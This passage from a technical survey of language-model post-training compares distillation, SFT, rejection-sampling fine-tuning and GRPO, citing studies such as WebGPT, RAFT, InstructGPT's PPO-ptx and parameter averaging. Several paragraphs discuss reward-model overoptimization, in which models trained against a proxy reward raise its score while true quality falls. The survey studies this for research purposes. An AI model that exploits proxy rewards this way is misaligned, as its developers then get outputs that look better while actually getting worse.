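Qiao and colleagues propose that distillation helps because the student succeeds more often at the start of GRPO and so receives more useful rewards. They prove that if the total KL divergence from student to teacher over a whole attempt is at most $\varepsilon$, their success rates differ by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. If the teacher succeeds 90% of the time and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the student must succeed at least 68% of the time. But the divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives $\varepsilon = 1$, and the guaranteed success rate falls to 19%.

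This explanation is reasonable for long tasks in which an unprepared model nearly always fails, but it can't account for Dong and colleagues' text results. The share of eight-answer groups that contained both successes and failures was 53.5% before distillation and 54.4% after it, so both models started reinforcement learning with about the same amount of signal.

#### Entropy

The entropy of reasoning words before reinforcement learning correctly ranks the final results of all seven models in Dong and colleagues' experiments within their setting. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse under RLVR* (2026), by Aphale and Liu, also links entropy before reinforcement learning to the final result. According to its title, too much SFT reverses the ranking of models through a loss of entropy.

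Other results count against entropy as a general explanation. Acikgoz and colleagues compared SFT and distillation checkpoints with overlapping entropies, and some SFT checkpoints with higher entropy still ended with lower scores. They cite a similar finding from Shen (2026), *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, where the higher entropy of distilled models did not predict a better final score. During GRPO, Acikgoz and colleagues' distilled models lost entropy as they improved, while their SFT models kept most of their entropy and improved little.

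Different measurements may explain part of the conflict. Acikgoz and colleagues averaged over all tokens, but uncertainty about which method to use could matter more than uncertainty about phrasing. The measure based on reasoning words can also mislead, because longer answers count for more in its average. For the SFT text model, it was 0.82 in correct answers and only 0.20 in wrong ones, so a few long, repetitive failures could make the entropy look low even if the model still considered several methods when its reasoning was going well.

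#### Closeness to the teacher

Ranking the models in the table by distance from the teacher also gives almost the same order as ranking them by final score. The exception is the image models with SFT and with no preparation, which finished only 0.4 points apart. But Acikgoz and colleagues found that continuing distillation can move the student closer to the teacher while its accuracy falls. GRPO reached 43.1% from their most accurate distilled checkpoint, at step 50, but only 38.5% to 40.8% from later checkpoints. A developer should therefore stop distillation when accuracy stops rising, even if the student could still get closer to the teacher.

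#### Training on the student's own text

The best-supported explanation is that preparation works best when it trains the student in the situations it will encounter during reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues tested this by training the student to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on either the student's own answers or the teacher's. After GRPO, training on the student's answers gave better results with both forward KL (64.9% against 59.2%) and reverse KL (63.0% against 61.9%). Both versions used full probabilities, so distillation's advantage doesn't come only from the extra information they contain compared with a single example token.

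Qiao and colleagues reach a similar result. Their distillation used only the teacher's most likely token at each position, so it gave the student no information about alternatives, but it still beat SFT. PEAR, too, works by giving less weight to text whose continuation the student would be unlikely to produce.

Kang and colleagues' models got worse with repeated passes over the same examples, which looks more like overfitting than a mismatch of situations. *When RL Fails After SFT* (2026), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, attributes failures of this kind to a loss of plasticity, which is a network's ability to keep learning. The experiments above don't distinguish loss of plasticity from memorisation, so either could be responsible.

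### When skipping SFT fails

SFT did poorly in many of these comparisons, but in one set of experiments skipping it was a serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on a collection of logic puzzles from base models, with and without SFT on about 100,000 correct solutions to other puzzles. The table sets their results beside the comparisons on models that had probably already gone through chat training:

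| Source and task | Starting model | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, puzzles | Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0% | 49.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, puzzles | Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0% | 53.3% |
| Dong and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 51.9% | 47.5% |
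| Dong and colleagues, images | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Qiao and colleagues, household tasks | Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 80.3% |
| Qiao and colleagues, science tasks | Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 61.9% |

The most obvious difference is the starting model. In the lower four rows, "GRPO alone" means that the researchers applied GRPO, without further SFT, to a model that could already follow instructions and finish an answer. Those results are therefore poor evidence that a developer can skip SFT altogether.

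The effect of SFT also depends on the task. Qwen3-4B-Base did well on mathematics without SFT, and Kang and colleagues found that most SFT datasets lowered its final mathematics score. On puzzles, however, SFT raised its score from 8% to 49.5%. Pretraining text contains a lot of worked mathematics but probably few solutions to these puzzles, which a program generates. The base model already succeeds at mathematics often enough for GRPO to learn from its answers. It probably solved the puzzles so rarely that, in most groups, every answer received the same reward, although Zhang and colleagues don't report its success rate before GRPO.

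The benefit from SFT also varied with model size, from about 6 points for the smallest model to about 40 for the two largest. The larger models may have learned enough from the examples to succeed regularly on the new puzzles, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model may still have failed too often for GRPO to improve it much. Replacing ordinary SFT with PEAR raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's final score from 13.1% to 38.3%, so for a model near the success rate that GRPO needs, how the examples are used can matter as much as having them.

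## Experiments comparing rejection-sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

Unlike on-policy distillation, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need no teacher model, so a developer who has a reward can use either or both. The practical questions are whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simpler method, can replace reinforcement learning, and whether running it first helps. For preference rewards, the main evidence dates from 2021 to 2023, and much of it concerns best-of-N selection without fine-tuning. The recent experiments that fine-tune on selected answers use verifiable rewards.

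### WebGPT: best-of-N against PPO

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked up answers with a text-based web browser and cited what it found. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. They then used the reward model for PPO with a KL penalty and, separately, for best-of-N, with N set to 4, 16 or 64.

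With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's answers 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. Applying best-of-N to the PPO model gave little improvement over applying it to the SFT model.

The comparison favours best-of-N in several ways, as Nakano and colleagues acknowledge. Best-of-64 had 64 attempts at each question, while PPO had one. Each attempt could also visit different web pages, and the reward model could then evaluate what each had found. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from SFT models and best-of-N, so it was probably less reliable on PPO's answers. Combining the two methods may have failed because both exploit the same reward model, or because PPO had made the 64 answers more alike.

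The 68% is also far below 98.5%, the highest win rate best-of-64 can reach when comparisons are judged by the reward model's own scores. Some of the gap comes from disagreement among people, and some comes from the reward model's error.

More SFT could have produced part of the same gain. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they first saw between SFT and PPO by tuning the number of SFT epochs and the sampling temperature. They also found that doubling the demonstrations raised a separate reward model's score by about 0.13, on a scale where one point corresponds to a 73% preference. PPO's 58% preference rate over SFT is worth 0.32 points on this scale, and best-of-64's 68% is worth 0.75. If the trend held, matching PPO would have taken about 2.5 doublings, for a total of some 34,000 demonstrations. Matching best-of-64 would have taken nearly six doublings, which would have been too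 expensive.

### How the two methods over-optimise a reward model

Human judgements are too expensive to use for mapping out where optimisation starts to do harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a "proxy" reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised the language model against the proxy. They used the gold model's scores to measure whether the answers had really improved.

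For a given KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it trained on. Take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ as an illustration. The gold score then peaks 1.48 points above its starting value, at a KL divergence of 55. More than three quarters of that gain has arrived by a divergence of 9, and all of it has gone by about 400. Best-of-N can't travel nearly so far, since even best-of-1,000 has a divergence of at most 5.9. A KL limit that suits one method would therefore be a poor guide for the other.

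Researchers also measure divergence differently for the two methods. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, calculate it from N for best-of-N and measure it directly for PPO. The best-of-N formula gives an upper bound, so this difference can't explain why reinforcement learning looks slower. The penalised objective can't explain it either, because its exact optimum reaches any given average proxy reward with the least possible divergence. The likely reason is that PPO also changes the model in ways that don't affect the reward.

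More important for choosing a method, Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. A developer who raises the proxy score equally with either method should therefore expect about the same real improvement, and about the same decline after the gold score peaks. This is evidence against Sessa and colleagues' conjecture that best-of-N is harder to over-optimise. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score.

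Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The most recent follow-up, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asks how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

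$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

for a KL divergence of $K$ and $M$ comparisons, where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Even with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Each doubling of the comparisons supports about 0.69 more KL divergence, which is roughly what doubling N uses up.

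Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score across all N up to 8,192 grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. They got almost the same fits for an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which they simulated without training a language model by reweighting 8,192 stored answers per prompt by the exponential of the proxy score. The experiment supports treating the two methods alike when planning how many comparisons to collect, but it doesn't repeat the 2022 comparison of how much KL divergence each method uses.

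### Fine-tuning on fresh selections

Two methods from 2023 repeat rejection-sampling fine-tuning over several rounds. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) draws new answers from the current model each round. In its original tests on chat with a learned preference reward, RAFT reached a higher reward than PPO. With ReST (reinforced self-training), the developer draws a large set of answers and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the required score each time, before drawing another set. ReST gets more training out of each answer, but the later passes use answers from an increasingly outdated model.

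Xiong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original RAFT, compared it with reinforcement learning again in 2025, this time on mathematics with a verifiable reward. In each iteration they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained on the correct ones. RAFT++ is the version with a correction for outdated samples and a PPO-style limit. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks:

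| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base model) | Llama 3.2 3B (chat model) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Repeated DPO | 48.8% | – |

Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model, while RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. The limit on the ratio was essential, because correcting for outdated samples without it gave worse results than plain RAFT.

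So training only on accepted answers can come very close to reinforcement learning. But this method differs greatly from Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 2, which generated a whole dataset from one model before any training. Xiong and colleagues drew 4,096 new answers before every few updates, which makes RAFT nearly on-policy. RAFT also needs as many samples as GRPO, so its advantages are mainly that it is simpler and uses no compute to train on wrong answers.

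### What the rejected answers contribute

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. By then, entropy had fallen much faster in RAFT++ than in GRPO. Xiong and colleagues argue that a model trained only on its correct answers soon stops trying different approaches, and that the wrong answers in GRPO delay this. They tested part of the argument by raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy then stayed higher, and RAFT++ performed better late in training. Some of the benefit of training on wrong answers may therefore be available without them.

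Training on wrong answers can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so when every answer to a problem is wrong, plain REINFORCE makes all of them less likely without indicating what would be better. Removing those problems helped REINFORCE more than any other single change they tried. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added little. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes largely from ignoring problems on which every answer is wrong.

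That explanation seems incomplete. Subtracting the average reward also gives a weight of zero to a group in which every answer is wrong, yet REINFORCE with that change alone did not improve. The tests can't settle the matter because they used one 3-billion-parameter model and measured success by the reward during training.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, report worse results for rejection sampling. They trained three small chat models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and averaged five English mathematics benchmarks:

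| Model | No further training | SFT on the same dataset | RAFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 19.8% | 18.7% | 8.7% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 17.2% | 14.8% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 32.8% | 27.7% | 36.0% | 37.3% |

(The paper prints 13.4% as the Llama model's starting average, but the five scores it lists average 17.2%.)

For the two larger models, the gap between RAFT and GRPO is just over a point, similar to the gap for RAFT++ on Llama in the earlier study. SFT on the dataset made both models worse, and RAFT beat it as well. The disagreement comes mainly from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose reward and answer length both collapsed within 20 steps.

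The same paper also tests negative feedback more cleanly, by setting negative advantages to zero and leaving the rest of GRPO unchanged. Scores fell by 8.6 points for the 0.5B model, 1.6 for the 1.5B model and 0.3 for the Llama model. Carrino and colleagues call negative feedback indispensable, which fits the 0.5B model but is too strong for the other two.

The reward may have contributed to the collapse. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and RAFT kept the highest-scoring answer to every problem. When all eight answers were wrong, RAFT could keep one that was in the right format, and the model would learn to imitate it. A developer can avoid this by discarding problems that the model never answered correctly.

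### Fine-tuning on one batch of samples

RAFT's good results depend on fresh sampling, and a comparison by Acikgoz and colleagues suggests how much can be lost without it. To get a better teacher for on-policy distillation, they tried to improve Qwen3-14B with a verifiable reward on about 16,000 mathematics prompts. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they sampled up to four answers per prompt from the original model, kept one correct answer and trained on the answers they kept. For reinforcement learning, they ran GRPO on the same prompts with eight answers each.

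GRPO raised the teacher's accuracy from 42.1% to 51.0% after 50 steps and 56.2% after 100. Accuracy then levelled off at about 57%. Fine-tuning the teacher on its own correct answers left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

The students' scores also show this difference. A 4-billion-parameter student taught by the original teacher reached 33.6% at its best. Students reached about the same with teachers trained on their own answers, apparently 33.4% to 34.9%, but reached 38.5% to 43.7% with GRPO-trained teachers.

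More sampling doesn't explain the result. The full GRPO run used about 128,000 answers, but the model had already gained 9 points after the first 50 steps, which used only 25,600. Rejection sampling needed more than 16,000 answers to get one correct answer per prompt, since the model was often wrong.

Several other explanations remain. The fine-tuning data came from a single round of sampling, with one correct answer per prompt and no incorrect ones. Qwen3-14B had already been through chat training, so it may have had little to gain from imitating answers it could already write easily. The fine-tuning learning rate was a tenth of the one Acikgoz and colleagues used for SFT on the student, although GRPO succeeded with the same low rate. In theory, a model that fitted its accepted answers exactly would solve every training prompt, so this one evidently either fell well short of that or didn't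 carry what it learned over to new problems. A second and third round of sampling would have shown whether the problem was the method or the single batch.

### Running rejection sampling first

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares rejection sampling alone, reinforcement learning alone and the two in sequence. The models write short programs to answer questions about weather data, such as what the lowest surface temperature in Antarctica is. An automatic check gives full credit for a number within 1% of the correct value and half credit within 5%, with similar rules for places, times and lists of anomalies.

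For rejection sampling, the models made about eight attempts at each of 710 questions. Yu and colleagues kept at most two fully correct attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer steps and shorter text, and trained on them for three passes. Reinforcement learning ran for 44 steps with four attempts at each of 16 questions per step. The scores come from 125 held-out questions, and the attempts are those used up to the selected checkpoint:

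| Training | Qwen3.5-4B score | Attempts | Qwen3.8-27B score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0 | 0.648 | 0 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.498 | about 5,680 | 0.675 | about 5,680 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 2,816 | 0.687 | 2,816 |
| Rejection sampling, then reinforcement learning | 0.521 | about 7,730 | 0.708 | about 7,220 |

Rejection sampling alone used twice as many attempts as reinforcement learning but improved both models less. On the smaller model, it achieved 58% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

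The results for the sequence are less certain. On the 27B model, the sequence beat reinforcement learning alone by 0.021, equivalent to full credit on fewer than three of the 125 questions. On the 4B model, it lost by 0.051, or about six questions. Yu and colleagues trained each version once and chose the best checkpoint using the same questions, so the 27B advantage could easily be chance. The 4B loss is somewhat better evidence, but it also needs to be replicated.

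If the loss is real, rejection sampling harmed the 4B model. Reinforcement learning added 0.178 to the original model's score but only 0.023 after rejection sampling. The preference for short, error-free attempts may be the cause. Kang and colleagues found that SFT on the shortest solutions often led to worse results after GRPO, and a model trained on few examples of recovering from errors gives reinforcement learning less to build on. It is odd, though, that the loss appeared in the smaller model, since weaker models should need more preparation.

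Yu and colleagues then used the best version of each model to start a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge scored written weather reports. The judge compared each report with a forecaster's, so its score is closer to a preference reward than to a check of correctness. Starting from these versions instead of the original models raised the final average score from three AI judges by 0.015 for the 4B model and 0.013 for the 27B model. Only the 27B model had been prepared with rejection sampling, and it gained slightly less, so there is no sign that rejection sampling helped in the later stage. In Apple's MintAct experiments, too, a rejection-sampling stage made almost no difference on the tasks later trained with reinforcement learning.

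### When the extra stage pays

These results give little reason to do rejection sampling first if the same model will go on to reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The sequence in *Zephyrus-R1* used more than two and a half times as many attempts as reinforcement learning alone, and the resulting change was between −0.051 and +0.021. A developer could use the extra attempts for a longer reinforcement learning run instead. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, but their reinforcement learning had made only one pass over the questions.

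Rejection sampling takes less compute when the samples already exist. For example, another model can learn from attempts left over from training specialists. Rejection sampling may also suit problems that the model rarely solves. If 1% of attempts succeed, 8,000 attempts yield about 80 correct answers, and the developer can train on those for several passes, while GRPO normally discards each batch after brief use. None of these comparisons started from such a low success rate, so the benefit on rarely solved problems remains a prediction.

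A developer who wants to avoid the complexity of reinforcement learning can reasonably use RAFT++ instead, provided that sampling continues throughout training. Sampling only a single batch is unreliable, since it improved the weather models but not the mathematics teacher.

Best-of-N without training requires generating N answers to every user's question. Best-of-64 generates 63 extra answers per question, so after about 84,000 questions it has generated as many extra answers as DeepSeek sampled in all of R1-Zero's training. Generating 64 answers could be worthwhile for a few difficult questions but not for every question to a popular chatbot. Nakano and colleagues found that choosing among a moderate number of answers was the best use of computing power, from 4 for their smallest model to 64 for their largest.

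Besides requiring compute for sampling, rejection sampling with a preference reward model exploits the same errors as reinforcement learning against that model. WebGPT gained little from combining PPO with best-of-N. If the developer also uses the fine-tuned model as the reference model, the KL penalty doesn't include drift from the first stage. Adding a rejection-sampling stage makes more sense if people compare the improved model's answers before reinforcement learning begins, as they did between versions of Llama 2.

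## Experiments on mixing supervised data into later training

In most of the training described so far, each stage starts from the parameters produced by the previous stage. The later stage's loss usually doesn't include the earlier data, so a model can lose an ability whenever doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Developers have tried to prevent this by putting earlier material back into the loss, the training data or the parameters. Some newer methods drop the separate stages and train on example answers and rewards in the same update.

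### Why a later stage can undo an earlier one

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove that either order of the two stages has a cost. For SFT followed by reinforcement learning, they assume that the SFT model matches the demonstrations exactly and that reinforcement learning reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The average SFT loss on the demonstrations then rises by

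$$C(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

This is zero if all the model's answers to each prompt score the same, and positive otherwise. In the earlier moon example with three possible answers and $\beta = 0.90$, the SFT loss rises from 0.80 to 1.16, while the average reward rises from 1.40 to 2.10.

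The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because SFT loss measures how closely a model resembles the demonstrations, and a model can become less like them without losing the skills they taught. A model that matches the demonstrations exactly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change raises it. In the example, the loss rises because the model gives fewer explanations full of engineering terms, which is what the developer wanted.

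For SFT after reinforcement learning, Niu and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning has reached a local peak in reward and that SFT moves the model at least some minimum distance away. The reward must then fall, mostly because they assume it starts at a peak. Without that assumption, they prove only an upper limit on how much SFT can raise the reward, so the reward could still rise.

The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B and a verifiable reward for judging whether English sentences are grammatical. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss rose at once and ended above the original model's. When SFT followed GRPO, accuracy dropped sharply and ended at about 67%, compared with 69% before any training. Since accuracy ended below where it started, the SFT stage may simply have been poor, so this small test is weak evidence about the effect of training order in general.

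Training a model on its own answers doesn't guarantee that it keeps old skills either. *Denser ≠ Better* found that on-policy self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher, sped up learning in a new field but didn't prevent forgetting.

Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and reinforcement learning as one joint problem. Their theorems don't establish this, because joint training would also end with a higher SFT loss than SFT alone. A better argument is that a later stage ignores which of its changes harm the earlier task. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its SFT loss is $9a^2 + b^2$, and its preference loss is $(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$:

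| Training | $a$ | $b$ | SFT loss | Preference loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| SFT, then preferences to the end | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| SFT, then preferences, stopped at the best moment | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Both losses together | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.40 |

The preference loss depends on $a$ and $b$ in the same way, so the second stage changes both at the same rate. Joint training mostly changes $b$, because changing $a$ raises the SFT loss much more. Stopping the second stage early avoids the worst result but still changes both parameters at the same rate. Real networks are far more complicated, and the totals depend on weighting the two losses equally. Still, the example suggests why a shorter or gentler second stage may not fully substitute for keeping the first objective in the loss.

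### Pretraining text in the PPO loss

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO with a preference reward made the model worse than GPT-3 at several older tasks. These included questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They call such losses an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added the pretraining objective to PPO:

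$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ is the weight of the new term. Each update raises both the reward of the model's answers and the probability of pretraining text. With $\gamma = 0$ this is plain PPO. Ouyang and colleagues call the mixed version PPO-ptx, and this is usually what they mean by InstructGPT.

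PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all the datasets and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to reverse the losses on DROP and SQuAD by increasing the KL penalty. The reward fell significantly, and scores on the two datasets never fully recovered. By contrast, they found a value of $\gamma$ that reversed both losses with little reduction in reward. Penalising drift from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model gave similar results, so the choice of reference model doesn't seem to explain why the larger penalty failed.

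This is probably because the KL penalty compares the models only on their answers to the training prompts. Only 2.6% of the customer prompts in the comparison data were questions to answer from a supplied text. A stronger penalty therefore mostly restricted the model on requests where developers wanted it to change. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text, so it can protect abilities that customers' prompts rarely require.

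The comparison of PPO with PPO-ptx doesn't appear to control for compute, since PPO-ptx also processes pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days for training the largest PPO-ptx model, compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, but they give no separate figure for plain PPO. Extra compute alone seems unlikely to explain the benefit of PPO-ptx, because plain PPO caused the performance losses.

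Meta also combined the two kinds of training for Llama 3, using DPO with an added SFT loss on preferred answers. Jiang and colleagues describe a related method that combines DPO with an SFT loss on the base model's samples to limit over-optimisation.

### Replaying the model's own good answers

A developer without the pretraining data can replay a smaller dataset instead. Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, tried this at Tencent with a 176-billion-parameter model and a preference reward. They had noticed that PPO made the model worse on examples the SFT model already handled well.

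Their method, selective rehearsal, starts with the SFT model's answers to the PPO prompts. It clusters the prompts by meaning, so algebra problems might be in one cluster and requests for help with a CV in another, and keeps the highest-scoring answers from each cluster. PPO then runs as usual, with an added SFT loss on these answers, weighted at 0.01. This amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning inside PPO, and selecting from every cluster prevents the kinds of request that score highest from dominating the data. Meta's reuse of earlier answers for Llama 2 had a similar purpose.

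Peng and colleagues also changed the reward model, because standard reward models gave noticeably different scores to programming and question answering. They suggest that PPO may then carry the style of high-scoring programming answers over to ordinary questions. Their "advantage model" scores an answer relative to the score expected from the current model on the same prompt, and training keeps the scores within a set range.

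GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's. One test set covered general requests, and the other contained 1,704 examples from the SFT test data, chosen to reveal forgetting:

| PPO with | General: wins | General: losses | Forgetting: wins | Forgetting: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 12.7% | 12.6% | 16.9% | 29.3% |
| Advantage model | 14.9% | 10.4% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
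| Advantage model and rehearsal | 15.8% | 9.8% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

Nearly all the improvement on the forgetting test came from the new reward model. Rehearsal added about ten wins and removed about eight losses out of 1,704 comparisons, which could be due to chance. All the PPO runs lasted 100 steps, but those with rehearsal required extra computation for its training loss.

Most of this apparent forgetting therefore seems to have come from a problem with the reward. PPO was learning something harmful under the ordinary reward model, and replaying good answers would have counteracted it without removing the cause. Peng and colleagues didn't test rehearsal with the ordinary reward model, where it might have helped more because there was more damage to repair.

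### Averaging the parameters from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the same kind of loss when the preference stage was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first ran SFT on OpenLLaMA-3B with ChatGPT conversations. Then, in each round, they sampled new answers from the current model and selected among them with a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness.

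As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Training a model on its own best answers can therefore cause an alignment tax, as PPO can. Training on one set of prompts changes how the model handles other prompts because every task shares the same parameters.

Lin and colleagues compared several remedies. They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, training only a small set of added parameters, and penalising differences from the SFT model's outputs. Each kept more of the old abilities, but at the cost of a lower reward. The best trade-off came from a method that needs no further training:

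$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The two sets of parameters come from before and after the preference stage, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a parameter went from 0.8 to 1.2, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 sets it to 0.9. Across a range of settings, averaging retained more of the old abilities for a given reward than nearly all the other methods. A smaller $\alpha$ still generally lowered the reward somewhat, so the trade-off remained.

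Replaying pretraining text did worse than averaging on two of three groups of benchmarks, even when Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much replayed text as preference data. That much text considerably increased the compute needed for training but was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The InstructGPT results are consistent with this, because Ouyang and colleagues compared mixing in pretraining text to increasing the KL penalty and didn't try averaging. Averaging also used the least compute, so compute can't explain its advantage. A developer can try many values of $\alpha$ after a single training run, whereas each new value of $\gamma$ in PPO-ptx requires another run.

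The effect of averaging varied across the network's layers. Averaging the lower layers, which process the text first, improved both the reward and performance on the older tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that different tasks share basic features there, such as representations of words, and that averaging gives the model a more varied set of these features. They therefore divided the network into parts and chose a separate $\alpha$ for each, which improved the trade-off further. They report similar benefits on Mistral-7B and with DPO.

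The two-parameter example shows why separate ratios can help. One shared $\alpha$ can only reach points where $a$ and $b$ are equal, so the lowest total loss is 1.67. With ratios of 0.1 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, averaging gives the joint optimum of 1.40. In a real network, the developer has to find such ratios for large groups of parameters at once, and the result may fall short of joint training.

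### Example answers inside the reinforcement learning update

PPO-ptx, rehearsal and averaging are meant to preserve what a model already knows. Several methods from 2025 instead use demonstrations during reinforcement learning to teach it something new. They target hard problems with verifiable rewards, where the model may never produce a correct answer to reinforce.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these methods, LUFFY, as a version of GRPO that adds expert solutions to the model's own attempts. For example, a group might contain seven attempts by the model and one expert solution, with an automatic check scoring all eight.

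If all seven attempts fail, their rewards are equal and ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. With the correct demonstration in the group, the demonstration gets an advantage of 2.6 and each failed attempt gets −0.4. If four of the seven attempts succeed, the demonstration and the four correct attempts each get 0.8, and the three failures each get −1.3. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The demonstration therefore has the most influence on problems the model can't solve and none on problems it always solves.

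The demonstration came from another model, so the update has to correct for the difference. The standard correction multiplies a token's advantage by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. If we treat the expert's probability as 1, the ratio is just the student's probability $p$. A token with a probability of 0.01 then has almost no effect, although it may be the very step the student needs to learn. LUFFY replaces $p$ with

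$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\lambda}$$

The table shows how strongly each method pushes up a token's log-probability, before multiplying by the advantage. It uses $\lambda = 0.1$ for LUFFY, whose values are $\lambda p/(p+\lambda)^2$:

| Student's probability | Ordinary SFT | Standard ratio | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

LUFFY makes its largest updates on tokens to which the student assigns a low but not negligible probability. Its updates are small for tokens the student already rates as likely. For very unlikely tokens, they are weaker than those of SFT, which should reduce the risk of mere copying. LUFFY combines these updates with the usual ones from the student's own attempts. The developer then samples new attempts from the updated student and repeats the process.

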